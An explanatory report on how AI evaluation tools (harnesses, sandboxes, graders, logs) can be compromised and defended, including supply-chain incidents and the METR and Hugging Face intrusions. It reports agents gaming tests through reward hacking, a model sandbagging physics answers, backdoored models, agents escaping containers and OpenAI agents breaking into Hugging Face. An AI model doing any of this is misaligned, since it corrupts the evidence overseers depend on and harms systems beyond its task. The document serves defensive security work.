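# The Security of AI Evaluation Tools: How Tests, Graders and Monitors Can Be Compromised and Protected

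## What evaluation tooling is and who might tamper with it

Evaluation tooling is the software for testing or monitoring an AI system and reporting the results. It includes the program that gives the system its tasks, the restricted computing environment where the system's code runs, the software that grades the answers, and the files that record what happened. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing firms all use it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes pre-release tests as the core empirical method for gauging how safe a frontier system is, and cites developers' safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

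A test result depends on the evaluation software working as its users believe it does. Somebody may alter the software, the system under test may deceive it, or the answer key may leak. In each case the score no longer describes the system accurately, and users usually can't tell from the score alone.

### From task to release decision

A capture-the-flag challenge is a convenient test to follow from start to finish. In this security exercise, the designers hide a short string, the flag, on a practice computer, and anyone who submits it solves the challenge. The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework with over 200 ready-made evaluations, includes such a test in a few dozen lines of code.

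The test starts from a file of tasks, each of which pairs a prompt with a target, here the flag. The target is part of the hidden data, the expected answers and unreleased tests that the evaluated system (the model or agent being assessed) must not see. A program called the harness reads the file and sends the prompt to the evaluated system, in this case an agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model requests a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model picks its next step. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which is 30 messages in one of the Inspect examples.

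The commands run inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that keeps the agent away from the rest of the machine. The sandbox is most often a container, a package of files and programs that runs as if it had its own computer. It actually shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Containers start quickly and are easy to copy, which suits a test with hundreds of tasks. Their isolation depends on the shared kernel and on correct settings, and *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) lists unknown kernel flaws and misconfiguration among the risks that remain after a tester has taken the standard precautions.

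The grader then decides whether an output passes. To check for the flag, it only needs a line of code that searches the answer for the right string. Other tasks need more, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists exact or approximate text matching, software tests, and one or more language models as ways to grade. A language model used as a grader is called a judge model. In Inspect's standard set-up for model grading, the evaluated system grades its own answers unless the tester names a different model.

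During the run, the harness writes a transcript, a record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends keeping full logs of both the evaluated system and the judge model. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Without these details, people may be unable to interpret the logs later.

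The harness then totals the passes into a score, and a person writes the report. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) introduces its January 2026 draft, treats analysis and reporting as a separate stage and mentions procurement among the decisions that reports inform. For a new model, the decision is whether to release it. Kirgis and colleagues describe the reasoning behind such a decision as a chain of inferences from score to capability, from capability to real-world usefulness, and from usefulness to safe deployment. A false score therefore distorts each later inference.

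Several of these parts keep running after release. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, whether a simple text search or a judge model. A scanner can work on finished logs or in real time, and one that runs on live traffic is a monitor. Deployed agents also typically run in sandboxes and produce transcripts. There is no answer key after release, because nobody has written down the correct response to a customer's request. Monitors therefore rely on rules and judge models, and if a developer reuses a judge model from the tests, any weakness the testers missed carries over to the monitor.

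### What security means for a test

Security engineers try to protect three properties, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies them to AI. Confidentiality means that sensitive information stays secret. Integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted. Availability means that a system works when people need it.

The tester must keep the hidden test data from the evaluated system and often from its developer, while the developer may want to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from everyone else, including the tester. Leaked tasks are a common enough worry that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme to test models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders cannot repeat a test that they cannot see, and Singh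 and colleagues list this tension between secrecy and repeatability as one that their controls leave unresolved.

Integrity covers the most parts of an evaluation. The tasks, harness, grader, transcript and report must all be the ones the tester intended, and the model tested must be the one customers will get.

Banerjee and Aarne consider availability well covered for commercial AI services, because an outage costs the company money. But a safety test has no paying customers, and a crash can produce a wrong result. If the harness records a pass whenever the grader fails to answer, it "fails open", and anyone who can crash the grader can pass the test. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks agent tests for cheating, examined six standard isolation measures one at a time and found that none removed this weakness.

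To protect these properties, a tester first has to decide which components to trust. A trust boundary separates components whose output the tester believes from those whose output the tester must check. In Inspect, for example, the harness collects terminal recordings from the sandbox, where the agent may control the files. A disguised file could once cause the harness to use its greater privileges to read a protected file. According to release notes from the UK AI Security Institute, the harness now refuses the read if an older type of sandbox cannot perform it under a restricted account. It prints a warning and leaves the recording out rather than risk exposing a protected file.

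The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantee depends on a component, whether or not the component is trustworthy. Zheng and colleagues include the host machine, the operating system, the container software and five checking components in their system's trusted computing base. They exclude the agent, its working files and most code that comes with a task. The grader is partly trusted, only within its own boundary and only on inputs that the system has already checked. A small trusted computing base is easier to inspect, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the base includes a folder the agent can write to.

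A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to construct another file with the same fingerprint. To detect tampering, testers can record the hashes of the task file and the grader before a run and compare them with new hashes afterwards. A hash by itself does not show who made it, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can avoid detection.

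A digital signature closes that gap. The signer uses a private key to produce a signature for one particular file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes checking hashes or signatures of a submitted model before an external test begins, so that nobody can substitute a simpler or cleaned-up model. A signature doesn't guarantee that a file is safe or scientifically sound because, as Singh and colleagues point out, the file may have been malicious, or merely bad science, before anyone signed it.

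### Four possible attackers

The evaluated system is the attacker closest to the test. It can reach whatever the harness gives it, which may include tools, files and the internet, and it always controls the text that the grader reads. It can compromise a test without malice, because training rewards high scores even when the system reaches them by a shortcut. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. They searched CAISI's old transcripts and found successes that came from cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and at least 4.8% on an internal test of known software vulnerabilities. The cheating agents in the internal test had crashed the target server with a flood of traffic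 instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

Zheng and colleagues report a much higher rate. They found reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the intended task, in 69% of 456 runs that people examined by hand. Those runs came from a pool of more than 31,000 public runs, and some contain exploits that researchers deliberately provoked, so the 69% figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Opportunities for reward hacking are widespread enough that tools such as BenchJack, the auditing agent in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), search for them automatically. Agents can also reach systems outside the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which, according to PYMNTS, renewed scrutiny of evaluation practice.

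The developer of the evaluated system wants to release it, sell it or see it top a ranking. It also has the widest lawful access, because it trains the model, chooses which version to submit, and often runs the test and writes the report. The closest threat listed by Singh and colleagues is a submitter who games a benchmark by exploiting public tasks, repeated submissions or the scoring rules. Passwords and access rules do little to stop a developer from misusing access it is entitled to, so somebody else has to check what it submitted and what it left out.

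Tlaie and Farrell rank outsiders on five levels of capacity, from hobbyists who run ready-made attack programs to state agencies that can exploit previously unknown software flaws. Outsiders can reach anything exposed to the internet, such as the interface a remote tester uses to query the model, and can get further in through stolen passwords or software packages that the test imports. They probably want the model's weights or the hidden data, but some may instead want to block the test or change its result, for instance to discredit a competitor or get a sabotaged model into use.

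An insider already has an account, and may be an employee or contractor of the developer, the testing firm or the cloud provider, with access to the stored results, the signing keys or the draft report. Singh and colleagues warn that such a person could alter logs, report selectively, leak proprietary data or overstate a result. Motives range from a grudge to a bonus that depends on the launch date. Tlaie and Farrell place a rogue contractor at the lowest level of capacity and the highest level of intent. They describe scenarios rather than count incidents, but the pairing is plausible because someone with legitimate access needs less skill to tamper.

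The categories overlap in practice. An outsider who tricks an evaluator into giving up a password gains an insider's access, and so does an agent that finds the same password in a file. Defenders should therefore first establish what each account or program can access, and then consider who is likely to be controlling it.

### Tampering and honest error

Many evaluation scores are wrong by accident. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, that understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. In their own study of a simulated airline help desk, faulty and ambiguous tasks hid nearly half of what leading agents could do, as measured by success in all five of five attempts. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* reports on research that found widespread weaknesses in public benchmarks, and it does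 not suggest that anyone planted them.

Tlaie and Farrell treat intent as a separate axis from skill. It runs from an evaluator who accidentally posts an access key in public to a state agency that plans an intrusion. Negligence can make an attack possible, so the two are not fully separable, but they call for different remedies. A bug doesn't change while testers look for it, and comparing results with other published scores will often expose it. A competent attacker targets the part of the test that decides the outcome, makes the result look ordinary, and may adapt once the testers change their checks.

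### What a false pass costs

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a chatbot 1,000 safety prompts, and it replies harmfully to 40 of them, a rate of 4%. The developer's rule is to release the chatbot only if the rate is below 3%. But someone has compromised the grader, and it misses half of the harmful replies. It counts only 20, so the reported rate is 2% and the developer releases the chatbot.

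If the grader raises no false alarms, the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of harmful replies that the grader catches: 4% × 0.5 = 2%. Even missing only 11 of the 40 harmful replies would have lowered the figure to 2.9%. The usual 95% interval around the reported figure runs from roughly 1% to 3%, which excludes the true value. This is because the interval accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but is calculated as if the grading were correct. Using 10,000 prompts would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

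A second reading of the replies helps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing a judge model's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. If a person rereads 100 of the 1,000 replies, chosen at random, the sample will contain two of the missed replies on average, though about one time in eight it will contain none. The attacker must also be unable to predict the sample, or they can make the grader grade those 100 correctly.

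A compromised test can do more harm than no test. Without a test, the developer would have had no figure to show and might have delayed the launch, limited access or added filters. The false 2% removed the reason for caution. Singh and colleagues formalize this effect by grading each kind of evidence that a claim D needs and capping the claim at the weakest grade: L(D) = min e(d), where e(d) is the grade for evidence of kind d. False assurance arises when corrupted evidence raises this minimum above what the real evidence supports. Excellent prompts and complete transcripts cannot make up for a bad grader, but a reader who believes the grader is sound will consider the whole result strong.

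The argument applies only where people act on the result. A developer that would have released the chatbot untested loses little by testing it badly. Even a damaged test can catch large failures. With the same grader, a chatbot that gave harmful replies to 10% of prompts would have scored 5%, and the developer would not have released it.

Whether a score that is too high or too low does the damage depends on what the test measures. If a test of useful ability gives too high a score, a company may hand work to an agent that cannot do it. The dangerous error in a test of hazard is a score that is too low. This includes tests of dangerous skills, such as attacking computer networks, where the evaluated system can look safer by doing badly on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because good results might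 bring a penalty. A search for suspiciously good scores would not have found this case.

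## Code, model files and data brought in from outside

Testers write only a small part of the software they run. The harness usually comes from a public repository and depends on many other packages. The model, the test questions and the files inside the sandbox are often downloaded too. The tester also supplies an API key, a secret string that lets the harness send requests to a model company's service, billed to the tester's account. An attacker who controls one of the downloads can compromise the evaluation before the first task starts, often with the same access as the tester.

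Public reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many flaws in AI software and attacks on it, but few confirmed attacks on evaluation tools. The two clearest, both from May 2026, were a malicious release of a library for checking model outputs and a breach at a company that hosts evaluations. Most other relevant cases are flaws that researchers reported to the maintainers, or attacks on general-purpose packages that evaluators also use. The confirmed losses were credentials, paid model usage and internal data. None of the affected organizations reported an altered test score, but this is only weak evidence that no scores were altered, because a false score would not show up on a bill the way stolen usage eventually does.

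### Packages and plug-ins

A package is a bundle of code that other programs reuse. Python programmers mostly get packages from PyPI, a public registry, and JavaScript programmers from a similar one, npm. When a harness imports a package, the package's code runs with the harness's permissions, so it can read the hidden answers, API keys and transcripts, and rewrite the grader or the score. The agent's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the package runs outside it.

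In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, the project's publishing token had leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious code ran as soon as a program imported any part of LiteLLM. It searched the machine for remote-login keys, passwords for code repositories and cloud access tokens, and sent them to a web address that resembled the project's own. It also installed itself as a background service with a harmless-sounding name, so uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the malicious code.

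The malware also collected environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) and ".env" files, where evaluators often keep their API keys. The set-up instructions for the UK AI Security Institute's *CVEBench*, a test of whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications, suggest putting the key in a .env file. The instructions for Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models and the applications built on them, tell users to set the key as an environment variable. Both methods are safer than writing the key into the code, but any package the harness imports can read the key from either place.

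On May 11, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, of guardrails-ai, a library developers use to check a language model's outputs. According to *CVE-2026-45758* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, researchers identified the bad version within about two hours, and PyPI then quarantined the project. The maintainers saw no traffic from the malicious version to their own servers and no sign that user data had left through their systems. This is limited evidence that no data was stolen, since malware normally sends what it steals to the attacker's server. The maintainers advised anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to replace every credential on the machine and check their GitHub account for changes they had not made.

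Plug-ins are designed to have even more influence. Socket's *inspect-ai* page notes that Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation framework, accepts scoring methods from other Python packages. A scoring plug-in decides which answers pass, so its author can change a result without exploiting any flaw. Promptfoo runs custom pass criteria, plug-ins and other code named in a user's configuration with the user's permissions and without a sandbox, so anyone who copies a stranger's configuration to repeat a published test also runs the code it names. Promptfoo's *Responsible disclosure policy* therefore advises users to treat configuration files as trusted code.

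LangSmith, a service for tracing and evaluating language-model applications, lets users fetch prompts by name from a public hub. Besides text, these prompts can include saved program objects and model settings that affect how the user's software runs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45134*, older versions of LangSmith's software treated an outsider's prompt the same way as one from the user's own organization. An outsider could therefore have changed the settings of a test whose wording looked correct. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.8.0 for Python and 0.6.0 for JavaScript.

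Safety scanners have also had serious flaws. ai-scanner, from the security group 0DIN, builds on NVIDIA's garak, which sends a model large numbers of hostile prompts to find its weaknesses. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41512* (2026) describes a flaw in ai-scanner's browser automation that let an attacker run code on the scanner's machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-41512* rates its severity 9.9 out of 10. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.4.1. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded a demonstration of the attack but no use by criminals.

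### Model files

A downloaded model is a folder containing the weights, a tokenizer (the file that converts between text and the numbers a model works with), settings, and sometimes program code. Many older weight files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file can include instructions that Python executes while it rebuilds the objects, so opening one from a stranger carries much the same risk as running their program. The code gets the permissions of the process that loads the file. If that process is the harness, the attacker can read the answer key or replace the model's answers with better ones.

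Flaws of this kind keep turning up in widely used software. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a library of image models that meant opening a malicious checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, could run code. Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models, maintains the library and fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26. Hugging Face's software also has a setting, off by default, that lets a model repository run its own code on the user's machine. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-46517*, LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, turned this setting on for all users until version 0.13.0.

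The most relevant case for testers is MLflow, open-source software for recording machine-learning experiments and storing the resulting models. Each stored model has a settings file that names the code module MLflow should use to load it. HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2026) explains that MLflow first looks for the module in a folder specified by the same settings file, which can be inside the model's own folder. Python runs a module's top-level statements on import, so an attacker's code in that module runs before MLflow calls the loading function. MLflow has no list of approved modules and does not check where the code came from. The flaw has existed since the first version, 0.0.1.

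An attacker can also replace a good model after it arrives. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-2651* describes an MLflow server that did not properly check who owned a file during large uploads, so one user could overwrite another's stored models. NVD's *CVE-2026-4137* describes temporary folders that other users of the same machine or shared drive could write to, which let them alter a model after it was downloaded but before it was loaded. The maintainers had only partly fixed the same type of weakness in an earlier attempt. Either flaw could cause a tester to evaluate a different model from the one the developer released, even if nobody touched the harness.

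An attacker without a password could run code on an MLflow tracking server because the server didn't check the file paths it received, according to Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Tracking Server Artifact Handler Directory Traversal Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-2033*. A researcher reported the flaw in July 2025, and the public notice followed in February 2026. The attacker's code would run under the server's own account, so it could presumably have edited or deleted the experiment results stored there, although neither record mentions anyone doing so.

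### Datasets and container images

Besides questions and answers, a dataset on Hugging Face may include a loading script, which is a Python program that downloads and prepares the data. techscoop's *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach* reports that, according to the company's documentation, users of relevant versions must explicitly allow such a script to run. A script that runs inside the harness has the same access as a malicious package. Someone who controls only the data can still do damage, for example by changing the expected answers so that wrong responses pass.

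In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face through the servers it uses to process datasets that strangers upload. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a processing machine. From there the agents took cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more precise account of the two flaws involved. The first involved a scientific data format that lets a dataset refer to content stored in other files. The loader followed such references to files on its own machine, which exposed its source code and environment, including secrets and tokens. A setting that blocks dataset loading scripts would not have prevented this, because a file that only points to other files contains no script. The second flaw was that the loader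 executed a configuration template as code.

Thousands of testers download models and data from Hugging Face, so it also matters whether the agents altered them. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

A container image is the set of files a container starts from. The UK AI Security Institute runs CVEBench in Docker, which runs containers, or in Kubernetes, which manages them across many machines. An image for this kind of test supplies the operating system files, the tools the agent may use and often the application it has to attack. Code in the image normally has only the container's privileges, so it threatens the rest of the machine less than a malicious package in the harness does. But a changed tool could still spoil the measurement by leaving the flag where the agent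 will find it or by making a correct exploit fail.

### Stolen keys and the attempts on METR

Evaluation companies hold their customers' API keys because they need them to query the customers' models. Braintrust, which hosts evaluations and monitoring for AI applications, discovered on May 4, 2026 that intruders had entered one of its cloud accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the intruders probably gained access to keys that customers had stored there. Braintrust confirmed that the breach had affected one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in usage. The company asked all customers to replace their keys as a precaution, according to the notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*.

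The value of a stolen key depends on what it gives access to. A key to a public model gives the thief free computing, while a key to an unreleased model, or to one without its usual safeguards, gives access that the developer has withheld from the public. For this reason, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models and often receives this kind of access before release, sorts its data and keys into four levels. From least to most sensitive, these are published material, unpublished results and keys for public models, private models and hidden reasoning, and companies' business secrets. METR restricts the two most sensitive levels internally, so most of its researchers cannot access them.

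In March 2026, a METR researcher without access to the two sensitive levels was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. The researcher controlled them through a web app written largely by AI. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a bug silently switched the login off and left the machine exposed to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app, METR suspects by looking through newly registered websites for hastily built AI apps. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, then added their own login key so that they could return.

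The thief used the API key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. METR lost no money because the model's developer had provided the credits for free, but this also helps explain why the theft took so long to detect. The key had no spending limit, and METR received no bill. METR's staff were used to heavy traffic and odd error messages from large evaluations, and not all users of its usage dashboard could see requests the developer had rejected for exceeding the rate limit.

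A second group of attackers targeted METR in early May. They appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They tried passwords stolen elsewhere, sent deceptive messages to staff and scanned new services as METR put them online, relying heavily on AI agents to find weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query its database through its public transcript viewer, and a bug in this feature made unpublished evaluation data readable. The database should have held no data from private models, but somebody had included some by mistake.

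An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had also probed the feature, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read any private data. It concluded that no sensitive information had leaked in either incident. This is METR's own account, although its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March theft. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, which suggests that the earlier logs had gaps.

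METR responded to the May campaign by turning off nearly all its public services while it investigated. It now runs public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so a mistake in the transcript viewer can no longer expose the main database. It also hired a security lead, began security reviews of researchers' public apps, and added spending alerts where model companies allow them. It banned or restricted the use of its credentials on outside machines and made them expire sooner.

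### Pinned versions and data-only files

The easiest defence against a malicious update is to pin each package, which means specifying the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. Testers who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM did not receive the March malware. The project's official container image, which uses pinned dependencies, was also unaffected, according to the maintainers' statement as relayed by janetteguzman (2026) in *LiteLLM*, a notice on an HP forum. Because a version number is only a label, a stricter pin records the package's hash, which is computed from its contents. For test data, the UK AI Security Institute's *CyberSecEval 4* downloads its questions from a fixed commit, a saved state of a repository identified by a hash of its contents. The institute does this for reproducibility, but it also keeps later edits out of the test.

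Pinning a tool to one version also keeps that version's flaws. A tester who had pinned ai-scanner at 1.4.0 would still have its critical flaw, and one weakness in MLflow has been there from the beginning, so no choice of version avoids it. Waiting a day or two before adopting new releases, except for urgent fixes, is a reasonable compromise. That delay would have been enough to avoid the malicious guardrails-ai version.

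For weights, the better defence is a format that stores only data. Safetensors, the most common one, holds arrays of numbers and a description of their layout, so the file contains no code for Python to run when it is loaded. Scanning pickle files for dangerous instructions is less reliable because an attacker can disguise them. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes how versions of the scanner picklescan before 1.0.1 missed hidden code.

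A safe weight format does not protect the other files in the folder. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) explains how HiddenLayer's researchers showed that changing a single entry in a tokenizer file can alter what a model appears to write. The model outputs the same numbers as before, but the tokenizer turns one of them into different text. In the demonstrations, this redirected web addresses, replaced one command with another and added a tool call that the user never saw. An agent under test could then fail a task it had solved, or seem to take a dangerous action that its model did not generate. Hashes of the weights would still match, so testers need to hash the whole folder to detect the change.

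### What a signature proves

Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing system, ties a signature to an identity, so developers don't have to guard a private key for years. The signer or automated build system proves its identity, receives a certificate and signs the file, and a public log records the signing. Holmes describes a project that applies Sigstore to models by signing a list of every file in the folder, including the tokenizer. A companion program for Kubernetes blocks any model that fails the check from starting. Holmes works for ControlPlane, a consultancy that sells supply-chain security, but the basic claim follows from how hashes work.

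The tester learns from the signature who signed the model and that nobody has changed it since. Three Google researchers quoted by ReversingLabs emphasize that this protects against a model host that swaps files or loses control of its servers. A signature does not reveal a backdoor or other harm that was already in the model when it was signed. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoored models that behave normally until a trigger phrase appears, and cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious training documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would sign the model, and the signature would be valid.

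A tester may also want to know how a published package was built from its source code. Build provenance is a signed record of the build system, source and procedure that produced a package. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard grades these records. At Build Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or reach the signing credentials. Level 2 is enough to expose an impostor who uploads a package under a trusted name, because the impostor cannot produce a signed record that lists the real project's repository as the source.

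Level 2 does not prevent attacks like the one in May 2026 on TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. Attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, and the malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral (SLSA, 2026). TanStack's automated checks ran code from outside contributors with the project's own privileges, which let the attackers plant files in a cache that the release process shared. When the next release ran, the planted code took the identity token from the build machine's memory and published the packages itself.

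The packages therefore carried valid signatures, and their provenance accurately named the expected repository, build service and procedure. A tester who checked all three would have accepted them. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 system would have stopped the attack because Level 3 rules forbid both the shared cache and access to the signing identity. The project is defending its own standard, but the argument holds for this route because the attackers needed the cache to reach the release process. Level 3 would not have corrected the unsafe setting that first let them in, and it cannot show whether the source code itself is malicious.

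Two other checks could have caught the packages. New packages appeared during release runs that ended in failure, and an alert for that combination would have revealed the attack within minutes. Independent groups could also have rebuilt the packages from the same source and compared them with the published ones. If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file, any difference points to tampering. Remote checks on secure enclaves depend on reproducible builds for the same reason.

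### Isolated loading and short-lived credentials

A signature cannot show that code is harmless, so testers also have to limit what the code can reach. They can load an unfamiliar model or dataset in a separate container or virtual machine that holds no keys, answers or grading code and has no internet connection. The harness then sends prompts in and takes text out. If Hugging Face's processing machine had held no secrets, the file-reading flaw would have given the agents little beyond the loader's source code. The template flaw would still have let them run code there, so the machine also needed to be cut off from the internal clusters.

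Complete isolation is hard to maintain because many tests need to install packages while they run. Testers often allow this through an internal mirror, a server that passes on copies from the public registries. The mirror then becomes part of the isolation boundary. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in one such mirror, JFrog's Artifactory. Isolation also doesn't protect against a model whose files have been altered to make it give false answers, because those answers leave through the permitted channel.

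Credentials should give as little access as possible for as short a time as possible. A tester can create a separate key for each evaluation, allow it to query only the model under test, cap its spending and cancel it when the run ends. Narrow permissions limited the March theft from METR, where the stolen key worked only on public models because the researcher who held it had no access to anything else. The theft lasted three weeks. A key that expired after one week would have ended it within a week, unless the attacker, who still had access to the machine, had also taken the replacement key.

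Short-lived credentials give less protection when malicious code is already running where they are used. In the TanStack attack, the attackers used a temporary token, issued for a single release, while that release was still in progress. A malicious package in a test harness can likewise use the harness's key until the run ends, and it can read the answers or change the grade without any key.

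## The sandbox in which a tested agent runs

An agent under test writes its own commands, and the harness runs them before anyone has read them. The tester has to treat these commands as untrusted code, with the added difficulty that the agent can try another command when one fails. The sandbox limits what the commands can reach.

### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox protects the host machine's files and programs. It also controls which other machines the agent can contact and which passwords, keys and tokens the agent holds. A gap in one restriction can let the agent bypass the others. For example, an agent that can write to a folder on the host may be able to edit the settings of the next test and give itself a network connection.

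In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes three sandbox plug-ins it publishes for Inspect. The Docker Compose plug-in runs a few containers and is the easiest to start with, the Kubernetes plug-in handles larger and more complex environments, and the Proxmox plug-in runs virtual machines for high-risk tests. An accompanying protocol grades isolation on three axes: tooling (which tools the model may call, and whether it can run code at all), host (how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on) and network. Testers choose a level on each axis for each evaluation. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and the AI testing organization Apollo Research adopt the plug-ins.

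Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, uses a trusted process outside the sandbox to make every call to the model, so the sandbox holds no model key that an agent could steal. The harness still has to read what comes back from the sandbox, and AISI notes that an agent might one day craft its output to attack Inspect's own code.

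Testers can also loosen a sandbox by accident. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the current documentation for this part of Inspect, the automatically generated Docker settings give the container no network access. A custom settings file replaces all of these settings, including the line that cuts off the network, so Docker allows outbound internet access unless the tester puts that line back. The sandbox also covers only the work that a tool sends to it. A custom tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, which the container's network settings do not affect. METR advises testers to inspect the final generated settings before a sensitive run, because Hawk does not yet test its own sandbox for escapes.

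Singh and colleagues sort the threats to a sandbox into ten classes. Four involve access to the sandbox's hardware or software by the system under test, by an outside attacker, by another customer on the same hardware, or through a poisoned package or plug-in. Two apply to robots and industrial equipment, where an attacker can fake sensor readings or inject commands. The remaining four concern people who handle tests and results: dishonest insiders, dishonest submitters, careless handlers who leak private data from logs, and decision-makers who treat a narrow experiment as proof of safety. These threats can cause two kinds of harm, and a sandbox can prevent one while still allowing the other. A containment breach spreads damage outside the sandbox, while evidentiary corruption damages the test or its record.

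### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

Programs get files, memory and network connections by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel. Because a container shares the host's kernel, one exploitable bug in that kernel can give the agent control of the host. Testers can add rules that block certain system calls, but the host's kernel still enforces those rules and handles the calls they allow.

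gVisor, an open-source sandbox, puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself and makes a much smaller set of requests to the host. gVisor's introduction for security researchers calls it an application kernel, to distinguish it from both virtual machines and system-call filters. Its purpose, according to gVisor's *Security Model*, is extra defence against untrusted code that exploits kernel bugs. An agent would normally need to find a flaw in gVisor before it could attack the host's kernel.

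A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. This usually provides the strongest isolation of the three options. However, gVisor's overview notes that virtual machines may use more resources and start more slowly, which matters when a test launches thousands of agents. MicroVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, reduce both problems. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent its own microVM and Linux kernel.

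A sandbox's strength depends on how it is configured as well as on the technology it uses. At Hawk's standard isolation level, many containers that task authors define run directly on the machine's kernel unless someone selects a stronger option, and METR warns users not to assume that gVisor is active.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* measures how well agents break out of containers. It introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which has 18 escape challenges. Each container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm. Advanced models told to escape often succeeded when the container had a common misconfiguration, such as excessive privileges. None solved the hardest challenges, which AISI estimated would take an experienced professional one to two hours. Every successful escape used a publicly known vulnerability. Each doubling of the computing budget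 raised the success rate by about the same amount.

Agents can now do more than those results show. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to their sandboxes. They also adapted a recently published attack on the Linux kernel to break out of a container.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers usually release a model with classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and replies. In a test of hacking ability, the classifiers would block the task, so the score would measure the classifiers instead of the model. The developer needs the model's score without them to decide how strong the safeguards should be. AISI, as a trusted testing partner, can have developers' classifiers disabled for the same reason. These tests therefore run the most capable models with the fewest restrictions, and safety depends mainly on the sandbox.

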